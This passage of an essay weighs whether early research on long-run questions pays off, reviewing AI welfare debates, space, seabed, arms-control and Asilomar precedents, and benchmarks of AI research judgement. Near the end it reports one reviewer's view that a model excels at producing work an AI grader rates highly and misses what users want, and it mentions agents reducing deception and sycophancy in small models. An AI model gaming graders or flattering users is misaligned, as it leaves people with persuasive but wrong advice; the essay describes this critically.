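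People have decided much less. 80,000 Hours reports that AI welfare is on the agenda at Anthropic, and that researchers at other major AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious. This is a change from a few years ago, but it doesn't commit the companies to much. The harder decisions are how much money or performance a company would give up to protect a system that might be suffering, and who could hold the company to its promises. Governments may also decide the question in a way researchers dislike, as US state bills against legal personhood for AI would if passed.

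Nobody yet knows whether any AI system is conscious, which theory of consciousness is right, or how to weigh the interests of a mind that would gain more than we do from everything we own. People can use the 2023 method to assess how well a system fits each theory, but they still have to choose among the theories.

### Whether the research caused the change

There is some evidence that research spread the idea. Shulman and Bostrom were writing about digital minds in 2021, before chatbots made the subject hard to ignore. The same few people were also involved at several stages, since Long led the institute's programme and then helped write both later papers.

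But AI was improving quickly at the same time. Once millions of people were talking to systems that could discuss their own feelings, somebody at an AI company would probably have started asking about AI welfare, whatever Bostrom had written. The Global Priorities Institute's papers on the subject all date from 2024 or later, which also suggests that philosophers were responding to the technology.

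The institute also studied whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. The roadmap was early, careful and by some of the same people, and Sandberg believes it helped to start a research community. Yet he describes the field as still small and specialised, and nobody has built an emulated human brain that would force companies or legislators to take a position. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that good early research doesn't bring a subject into company practice until the technology makes it pressing.

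The research may have mattered more for how AI companies later approached the question of consciousness. When people at these companies began to ask about it, they could draw on an existing vocabulary, a method of assessment and a handful of people who had thought about the subject for years. Without these, companies might have asked the question a little later and handled it worse. This would be easier to judge if someone interviewed the people who made the decisions and asked what they had read, when, and what they would have done without it.

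### Influence and being right

Even clear proof of influence wouldn't show that the research was correct. The UN Secretary-General's office invited Ord to advise it after he published *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. He contributed to a major UN report whose proposals included regulating AI, creating international bodies to deal with existential risks, and setting up a lab to monitor long-term problems. 80,000 Hours presents this as a sign that policymakers take such ideas seriously.

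It then gives a much less encouraging example. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich warned vividly of imminent worldwide famine. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth, and China introduced its one-child policy. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or pay rises. The fears turned out to be wildly exaggerated, and the measures were unnecessary and often very harmful.

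Ehrlich's book would score far higher than Ord's on a simple count of the governments that acted. How much Ehrlich's book influenced them is uncertain, since they had other sources and motives, but the same is true of the successes that macrostrategy researchers claim. People who take credit for a UN report on this kind of evidence should also accept blame for a bad policy when the evidence is similar.

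Ehrlich expected famines soon, and when they didn't come, people could see he was wrong. A mistaken theory of who should own distant solar systems could shape treaties for centuries before anyone had a similar chance to notice the error. Until then, people would take citations, invitations and new organisations as signs of success.

Sandberg recalls that the institute thought AI could become transformative in the not-too-distant future when most mainstream thinkers didn't expect it to progress very fast. Events since then have strongly supported the institute's view. It judged well which subject would matter, but that doesn't show that its advice on governing AI was good.

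Nanotechnology is harder to interpret. Daniel had a vague sense that people in the field worried more about it in the 1990s and 2000s than in 2020. Someone suggested to him that learning that nanotechnology wasn't a major existential risk might count as a new insight. He couldn't tell whether anyone had discovered this or whether people had just become more interested in AI, and he wasn't sure the new view was correct.

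Insiders have reasons to judge the field generously, and people who decided it was worthless probably left without answering any surveys. Still, Baumann, Daniel and the reader of the essays had spent years, or at least many hours, on the subject, and all three said it had produced few major new ideas lately. Their admissions are more convincing than the praise. Outsiders would better judge whether the advice was sound, especially if they sampled old recommendations before learning which had become popular. They would also need cases old enough for the results to be known.

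## What happened when governance work was done before it was needed

Some early governance work is now old enough to judge. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, people wrote rules for outer space, the deep seabed, nuclear missiles and genetic engineering when these fields were new or had yet to develop. Some of those rules have lasted almost 60 years, but governments rewrote others before they took effect.

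### The Outer Space Treaty

Lawyers were writing about space law long before anyone could reach space. The Czech lawyer Vladimír Mandl published a book on the subject in 1932, but governments took little interest until the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. The UN set up a committee on outer space the following year.

By then, engineers understood rockets well, and governments knew that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. But nobody knew whether the Moon held anything worth owning.

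Lawyers and diplomats contributed a short list of principles, which the UN General Assembly first adopted in nonbinding resolutions. In 1961 it recommended that no nation be allowed to appropriate celestial bodies. In October 1963 it unanimously called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The 1967 treaty, which SpaceNews reproduces, cites the 1963 resolution in its preamble. The treaty made both principles binding and also banned military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* calls it the second "nonarmament" treaty, after the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, meaning that it keeps weapons out of a place where nobody has put them yet.

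These rules were needed at different times. Both superpowers could have put nuclear weapons in orbit in the 1960s, so that decision was urgent, but nobody has started mining the Moon yet.

No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and none has claimed territory on the Moon. The weapons rule was fairly easy to keep because ground-based missiles were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. It may soon become harder to keep. In 2024 the US accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

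The ownership rule has needed more work because it doesn't settle whether selling lunar ice counts as appropriation. The UN tried to fill this gap with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. No country that has launched people into space on its own rockets has joined it.

### Seabed mining rules that changed before anyone mined

Work on governing the seabed began in 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed making the ocean floor beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind. He feared that countries with advanced technology would otherwise divide it among themselves. Two years earlier, John Mero had published a book about manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed. Mero thought that mining 10% of them would supply enough metal for thousands of years.

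Scientists had known about the nodules since 1873, but nobody knew what it would cost to mine them. Companies seemed likely to find out soon. In 1970 Deepsea Ventures tested a system for lifting nodules from about 800 metres down (Carboex 2024, *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean*), though the richest deposits are several times deeper.

According to *Participatory Scope of the Common Heritage Principle*, a 2024 law article, seabed minerals once seemed "an almost fairytale solution" to many concerns, including poor countries' need for capital. Estimates of the mineral wealth fell during the negotiations, but many developing countries didn't accept the lower figures. When some delegates urged caution, others replied that all the optimistic figures had been published.

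Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention set out a very detailed plan for a seabed mining industry that didn't exist. It created the International Seabed Authority, to license mining and share the benefits, and an international mining company called the Enterprise. President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of Part XI. Most other industrialised countries signed but put off ratifying.

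By 1990, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, and governments had come to rely more on markets. The Secretary-General began informal talks to win over the industrialised countries. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when the convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would take effect a year later whether or not those countries joined.

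Developing countries opposed renegotiating Part XI, and few governments wanted a new conference that might reopen the rest of the convention (Anderson 1995). Governments therefore wrote a separate agreement that states must read together with Part XI and that prevails where the two conflict. Brown (1995) writes in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI* that the agreement "in effect substantially amends" the original rules. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

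Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, compares the changes with the objections the US had raised in 1982. These are some of the main ones:

| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling on seabed output | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Miners had to transfer it to the Enterprise and developing countries | Governments have a general duty to cooperate |
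| The Enterprise | States had to fund its first mine site | States don't have to fund it, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Voting | An assembly with one vote per country set general policy | The assembly shares this power with a smaller council, where three industrialised countries can block most decisions |
| Amendments | A review conference could impose them on a country | The US can block them |
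| Payments | Detailed terms, including a $1 million annual fee | General principles, with details to follow when needed |

As the last row shows, the negotiators had learned to put off detailed new rules on payments, production limits and a compensation fund, which they judged neither necessary nor prudent until mining was imminent. But they still misjudged what would matter later. During the talks they dropped environmental protection from their list of problems because it no longer seemed controversial. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, largely because so little is known about deep-sea ecosystems, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

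The agreement also included a deadline. If a country whose company plans to mine asks for rules, the Authority's council has two years to adopt them. After that, Oxman writes, the council must provisionally approve an application even without rules. Nauru made such a request in June 2021, and the council did not adopt rules within the two years. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reports that the Authority has still not approved a commercial mining contract under this provision, and that most states think it can't do so without rules.

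The mining rules may now be needed, but they aren't ready. Negotiations will continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a research institute's account of the July meetings. Companies holding exploration contracts have spent much less than they planned, and they blame the missing rules. So the long wait for mining may be partly a result of the unfinished governance work, as well as a reason for it.

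The US never joined the convention, even though the 1994 agreement met most of its objections. It is now considering applications to mine the seabed in international waters under its own law. In November 2026, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued over an earlier step in the process (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

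The general principles have lasted better than the details. The Authority has 172 member states, and those at the July meetings unanimously defended its exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed. Parts of the convention may even bind countries that have not joined it. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi 2026) argues that customary law requires the US to assess environmental damage and prevent pollution, whether or not it accepts the rules for sharing the minerals. If that is right, environmental rules that hardly anyone disputed in the 1990s could turn out to be among the most useful parts of the convention.

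### Arms control theory around 1960

Researchers began developing modern arms control theory in the late 1950s. They knew much more about their subject than Pardo knew about his. Nuclear weapons had existed for over a decade, and both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers. The new development was missiles that could cross continents in about half an hour.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) grew out of a summer study the year before. It argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely even if they kept their weapons, and that the main concern was whether either side would gain by striking first. Most earlier proposals had been for disarmament.

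Suppose two rival countries each keep 100 bombers at ten airfields. Ten accurate missiles could destroy either side's whole force on the ground, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack first, if only because it fears the other will. If each side instead puts its weapons on submarines that the other can't find, attacking first achieves very little. So both countries can be safer when their enemy's weapons are well protected. By the same logic, defending cities against missiles can be dangerous, because a country that expects to shoot down a weakened counterattack has more reason to strike first.

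These ideas were already needed, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made that obvious. Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline in 1963. The argument about missile defences took longer to have an effect. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. American researchers had been discussing the idea with Soviet scientists for years. It is hard to say how much those discussions mattered, because missile defences were also expensive and didn't work very well.

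The hotline still exists, and both countries still work hard to protect their nuclear forces from a first strike. The treaties have been less durable. In 1972 the two countries also limited the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile. They then added warheads, which made striking first more attractive again, and they had to deal with the result in later treaties. The US left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

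### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists started worrying about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria, but postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread and put people at risk of cancer. In 1974 he and several others publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

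The scientists knew how to carry out the experiments, but not whether the resulting organisms could harm anyone. Their main contribution was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Ordinary laboratories could do the safest work, while riskier experiments needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments.

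The need was immediate because laboratories were waiting to start. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded, and began to relax them about two years later as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared. The NIH kept the principle of matching precautions to risk but dropped many of the specific restrictions.

This makes Asilomar a success as a way of making decisions under uncertainty, but nobody can tell whether it prevented an accident. If most of the experiments were safe all along, there may have been no accident to prevent. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but the agreement they reached isn't evidence that scientists would have agreed on those subjects.

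### What separates the cases

The Outer Space Treaty offers an unusually good comparison, because the same negotiators wrote its rules on weapons and on ownership. The weapons rule addressed a decision the superpowers faced at the time, and what it forbids is fairly clear. Nobody had to decide who could own lunar ice in 1967, and the treaty left that question open. Asilomar and the hotline, like the weapons rule, dealt with decisions that couldn't wait.

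But the seabed negotiators also thought their decision was close. A company had already tested its equipment, and published estimates supported the assumption that mining would start in the 1980s. Being close to a decision may help people write good rules, but they can misjudge how close they are, which is a problem for anyone trying to act before an opportunity passes.

Having few parties may also help, though two of the cases don't fit this pattern well. The US and the Soviet Union could settle the question of weapons in orbit mostly between themselves, while more than 150 countries took part in the seabed negotiations. But the ABM Treaty had only two parties and ended when one of them left. The Asilomar recommendations had to work in a great many laboratories, and NIH could make them work because it paid for much of the research. Even so, the scientists' agreement didn't reassure people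 living near the universities in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council stopped some experiments there for several months in 1976.

People may find it easier to agree on what to avoid than on what to build. Nobody wanted an accidental nuclear war or an epidemic from a laboratory. But countries also broadly agreed that they should avoid a scramble for the seabed, and the General Assembly endorsed the common heritage principle in 1970 with no votes against. That agreement didn't settle who should pay for the Enterprise or how much miners should be allowed to produce.

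Room for revision clearly helped after Asilomar, when the NIH could change its guidelines without a treaty, and at Intelsat, whose members had agreed in advance to renegotiate. The Outer Space Treaty is an exception, because states have never amended it. Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention is a different kind of exception, because it was supposed to be hard to change but governments changed it once enough of them wanted to.

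Detailed rules seem to have caused the most trouble when their drafters had little experience to draw on and the procedure for changing them was slow, as with Part XI. The Asilomar rules were also detailed, but scientists could soon see which were too strict, and NIH could relax them. The ABM Treaty set exact limits on interceptors and launch sites and lasted 30 years, but its negotiators were dealing with defence systems that already existed. The Outer Space Treaty avoided the problem by leaving out most of the detail, and states are now arguing about what it left out.

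If this is right, a formula for dividing other solar systems would probably end up like Part XI. A temporary ban on sending probes there is more like the rule against nuclear weapons in orbit. But the ban would be harder to agree on if many countries or companies could launch a probe.

### A search for prescient actions

None of these four cases very closely matches work on problems that are decades away. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for better examples: people who had acted on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without much scientific support, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether they were succeeding.

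It found leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher then spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 cases and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

- how many years ahead people acted
- how new the threat was
- how little support the effort had from scientists in general
- how complex a prediction the solution needed
- how specific the solution was to that threat
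- how little feedback people got while working on it
- how severe the threat was

The first criterion had 20 of the 44 points of weight, and feedback had 10. A high score therefore means that people acted early and with little guidance, and doesn't measure whether they succeeded.

No case clearly qualified. The average score was 5.6, and no case scored higher than the 7.24 AI Impacts gave Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret in the 1930s. AI Impacts included Szilard and Asilomar, which scored 5.70, for comparison because it had already investigated both in depth. The survey classes Asilomar as a response to a threat that had already emerged. The treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons scored 6.14 and seemed worth more study. The hotline scored only 3.90 because it was a simple response to an existing problem and the main obstacles were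 political.

AI Impacts counts six promising cases but describes only five: antibiotic resistance, the nuclear treaty, encryption that quantum computers can't break, preparation for solar storms, and a fungus that threatens bananas. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin could produce resistant bacteria, and AI Impacts dates the first documented cases more than 20 years later. But doctors had reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci by 1944, so Fleming's warning was probably much less prescient than the score suggests.

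The main difference between these cases and work on AI risk is that people in these cases got more feedback. Even the Swiss, who built mountain defences against an invasion that hadn't come, could learn from battles elsewhere which weapons and tactics worked. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case AI researchers will probably get some too, or that AI may be an unusual problem. Quantum-resistant encryption gives some support to the first explanation. Cryptographers started on it long before any quantum computer could threaten existing codes, but they could test each other's proposals by trying to break them. A proposal for governing superintelligence is harder to test this way.

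AI Impacts calls its ratings highly subjective and very uncertain. For each case the researcher also gave a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80% larger. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score, so a longer investigation could find that some of them qualify. The survey shows that clear examples are hard to find in 10 to 20 hours, which is much weaker than showing that there are none.

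### Why these cases can't give a success rate

People remember early work mainly when it led to something. The four cases produced treaties, official guidelines and famous books, which is largely why researchers can still study them. A committee that spent five years on rules for a technology that never arrived might have left only a few papers.

Historians can badly distort the record by writing about successes more often than failures. Suppose 20 of 100 early attempts at governance helped. If historians wrote about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, their books would contain 16 successes and 8 failures. A reader would conclude that early work succeeds two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one in five.

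The bias can also make early work look less useful than it was. If early work prevents a problem completely, people may forget there was a danger or decide that the effort was wasted. Such a case would be hard to tell from one like Asilomar, where many of the fears were probably exaggerated.

Four cases would be too few to estimate a success rate even if they had been chosen without bias. If three of four randomly chosen early efforts turned out well, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It is also unclear which of these four cases count as successes. The seabed regime failed if the aim was to have workable rules ready before mining, but it arguably succeeded if the aim was to stop countries from claiming the ocean floor.

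AI Impacts reduced the problem a little by including some predictions that proved wrong, such as Paul Ehrlich's warnings of famine. But it still relied on cases that somebody remembered or could find online. A better test would start from a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every proposal in the space law journals of 1960, and follow each proposal to the present. Most probably had no effect, and it would be useful to know whether that was because they were bad, the need for them never came, or nobody in government read them.

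## Whether AI systems will be able to do this research

The case for postponing long-run questions assumes that AI systems will be good at open-ended strategic research before the decisions have to be made. If they become excellent at mathematics and engineering but remain poor at judging institutions, people who put off deciding how a superintelligence project should be controlled will have little more help with that decision than they have now. AI systems have already solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so the main doubt is whether they will be as good at work whose results nobody can check.

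### A proof and a proposed institution

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

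Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange its ideas are. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job.

Quick, reliable checks also help an AI find an answer. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman argues that some AI models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on almost any task in training. He expects this to go furthest where small advances are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. Spending much longer on a draft treaty would help an AI only if it could tell whether each new draft was better than the last.

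Lean could check a small part of such a treaty. If someone wrote the voting rules of Forethought's draft in Lean, an AI could prove whether the US could ever make major decisions alone. But the proof would assume that every member obeys the result of a vote. A government that controlled a superintelligence might not, and there are no axioms from which to prove what it would do.

Governance questions also have no agreed statement to prove. Mathematicians have known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says since 1859, but people don't agree on what a treaty about superintelligence should achieve. Experience won't settle the matter either, because countries would probably set up such a project only once, and nobody would see how the rejected design would have worked.

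### When researchers have a number to improve

AI agents can also do well without proofs if they can measure their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

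This result is striking in a field often called pre-paradigmatic, but as the title suggests, people had already described these failures well. To measure sycophancy, for example, someone can present a model with users' mistaken opinions and count how often it agrees. An agent can try a remedy, count again and keep whatever works, and it can repeat this many times, especially with small models, which take little compute to run. The same count allows a fair comparison with the human researchers, because nobody has to judge whose idea sounds better.

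Somebody still has to choose what to measure, and governance research has no obvious measure. Researchers could simulate a hundred countries and ask an AI to design an agreement that as few of them as possible would break. The AI might find one that almost none of them break. Whether that agreement would work outside the simulation would depend on how closely the simulated governments resembled real ones, and how real governments would behave is most of what the researchers are trying to find out.

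### Whether AI models can pick the better proposal

When there is nothing to measure, someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgment about AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

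Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. After they limited each proposal to ten pairs, 92 remained. The models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score for each proposal from the two raters who hadn't discussed it with that researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and the worst about 41%. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance, and Astra, an OpenAI model, scored below it.

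With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored only slightly above that range, and a score a little under 50% wouldn't show that Astra does worse than guessing. Still, the rerun gives no sign that models are getting better at this task, although they have improved greatly at others.

Some of the gap may come from habits that developers could correct. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was only 60%, which implies that it was wrong on roughly three-quarters of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

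The comparison also somewhat favours the researchers, because they talked to each other before settling on their scores and the models didn't. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, though most of the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way didn't clearly benefit. But the researchers had little time too, about ten minutes per proposal including the discussion.

### What the experts' labels measure

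The labels in TASTE record which proposal an experienced researcher preferred, not which one would have led to better research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points every time it correctly disagreed with them.

The researchers also disagreed with each other a great deal before Baig and colleagues filtered the pairs:

| Whose choices | How often they matched another researcher's |
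|---|---|
| Researchers at any confidence, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident researchers, after discussion | 68% |
| Researchers on the final 92 pairs | 77% |
| Fable 5 on the final 92 pairs | 60% |

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and another 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

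Disagreements of these last two kinds are probably more common in governance. TASTE's proposals were for empirical research, so the raters could at least imagine the results. Someone comparing two plans for dividing other solar systems can't do that, and may not share the planner's idea of fairness. Muehlhauser found "very little consensus" among experienced people even about much nearer goals. If a version of TASTE for governance filtered its pairs in the same way, it might have few left, and those would exclude the contested choices on which people most need help.

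TASTE is fairly weak evidence that AI would be bad at governance research, but it is better evidence that people would struggle to tell whether AI was good at it.

The accuracy of the judge matters more as proposals become easier to write. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 governance proposals and 50 of them are good. A judge that classifies 60% of both the good and the bad ones correctly will keep 30 good proposals and 380 bad ones. At 77%, it will keep about 38 good ones and 219 bad ones. These percentages are only illustrative, because choosing between two proposals is a different task from classifying each one as good or bad. In either case, people would still have to read hundreds of proposals to find a few dozen good ones, and they might also fail to recognise them.

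### Judging arguments instead of answers

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. For example, two lawyers might disagree about who should own distant solar systems but both notice that an objection confuses owning a star with owning the energy collected from it. This makes it possible to test AI on questions that have no agreed answer.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three such tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They were interested in tasks without practical feedback, which call for the kind of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI. These tasks are much closer to long-run governance than a maths competition is.

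According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the main dataset contains 560 short position statements and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts rated how good the arguments were, and a model scores well if its ratings correlate with theirs.

The experts gave 2,140 ratings in all, so more than half of the arguments must have had only one rater. For those arguments, a low score could mean that the model reasoned badly or that the rater held a view another expert would not share. The experts also rated objections one at a time, but a funder deciding whether to support AI regulation may have a dozen reasonable arguments on each side. The hard part is weighing them against each other, as in the cases Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

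Developers might use the same ratings to train better models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* considers this, partly because much alignment research involves weighing complex arguments without a verifiable truth. A model trained this way may learn what these experts find convincing, including their mistakes. A few experts from one small research community could then shape the advice that many governments receive.

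### Existing concepts and new ones

One reason to do some of the thinking now, according to *Which questions can't we punt?*, is that AI may master research within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones.

AI systems might be better at research that uses existing concepts than at inventing new ones. A researcher who already has the concepts knows roughly what the options are and what would count against them, and an AI can learn from thousands of examples of such work. There are far fewer examples of people inventing a useful concept. It is also hard to reward an AI for inventing one, because other researchers may take years to discover whether it helps.

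Arms control shows how much it could matter whether AI systems can raise new questions. An AI set to work on arms control in the 1950s might have written thousands of better disarmament plans without ever considering who would gain by striking first, the question Schelling and Halperin asked.

Digital minds may need a similar change. Most legal systems give rights to individuals, but it isn't obvious whether an individual AI is a trained model, one running copy of it, or a group of copies working together. If nobody questions the usual concept, AI systems could draft hundreds of careful laws that all treat each copy as a person. A better way to describe such minds, found in 2026, would improve all that later work, so it would be much less likely than an ordinary policy paper to become redundant.

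*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose research directions. It gave agents the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them propose new work in four areas, and compared their proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, the agents matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

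That fits the idea that AI can follow a field more easily than it can decide what to do next. But a proposal built on a good concept that nobody used in 2026 would also have scored badly. A test that rewards agreement with human researchers can't show whether AI can come up with better concepts than theirs.

The argument also assumes that people can invent the concepts in time. Flynn couldn't explain how anyone does this, and most people who assessed recent macrostrategy research found few major new ideas in it. If people produce only one or two useful concepts in five years, and AI then produces dozens in a month, the early work will have added little. It would still have been worthwhile if AI took ten years longer than expected.

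### The speed of recent progress

Predictions that AI will be bad at something have often been wrong. Even superforecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Weak results on TASTE in 2026 may likewise be out of date by 2028.

AI models have improved quickly at one kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) measured how well they design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI wrote the code, so the test didn't reward skill at programming. If a model reached an expert's score with half the computing power, Sherburn counted it as having twice the expert's taste.

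The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. On this measure, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn looked at the quality of the models' final results instead, the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months throughout.

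Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on TasteVal. He adds that the test may really measure experimental design, that it has attracted serious criticism, and that leaked information may have helped Astra. Even so, the model at the top of TasteVal scored below chance on TASTE. A model with a bad idea in TasteVal sees the experiment fail and can try something else, but TASTE provides no such feedback. People designing institutions for the distant future also have to work without it.

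Mowshowitz doesn't expect a lack of research taste to hold AI back from improving itself. He also describes the model Astra as highly intelligent but short on wisdom. He says it can solve extremely hard problems yet struggle to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but a government that asked such a system for advice and had another AI grade the answer might get advice that is persuasive but wrong.

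The order in which these abilities arrive may matter more than how good AI eventually becomes. Experiments in AI research give quick feedback, so AI may learn to speed up its own development before it learns to judge institutions. The decision about who controls a superintelligence project would then come sooner, but good advice on it would not. The gap could be short if AI researchers soon find ways to train better judgement, but the decision could fall within even a one-year gap.

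### Help that people can check now

AI can help people design institutions even if it lacks good judgement about whole institutions. It can look for loopholes in a voting rule, as in the draft treaty, and a person can confirm each one with a little arithmetic. It could also read every proposal in the space law journals of 1960 and trace what became of each, while historians checked a random sample. Few researchers would have had time for this before, and it doesn't require trusting the AI's opinion of the proposals.

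Criticism is another good use of AI systems, because people can often recognize a sound objection that they couldn't have thought of themselves. But a thousand copies of one model would have the same blind spots. Researchers would learn more by comparing objections from different developers' models, although these may have been trained on much the same books and websites.

Tools like these could also make things worse. One of the early problems that *Which questions can't we punt?* lists is making sure that AI helps research "instead of burying us in convincing-seeming slop". Bad arguments used to take some effort to write, which limited how many there were to answer. The number of AI-written papers will grow much faster than the number of experts able to answer them.

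Vaintrob and her colleagues also warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI's strategic advice. Some reluctance would be sensible. If an AI recommended that a country give up part of its control over a superintelligence project, officials who distrusted the reasoning couldn't verify it with a proof checker like Lean, and they would have good reason to ask who had trained the AI.
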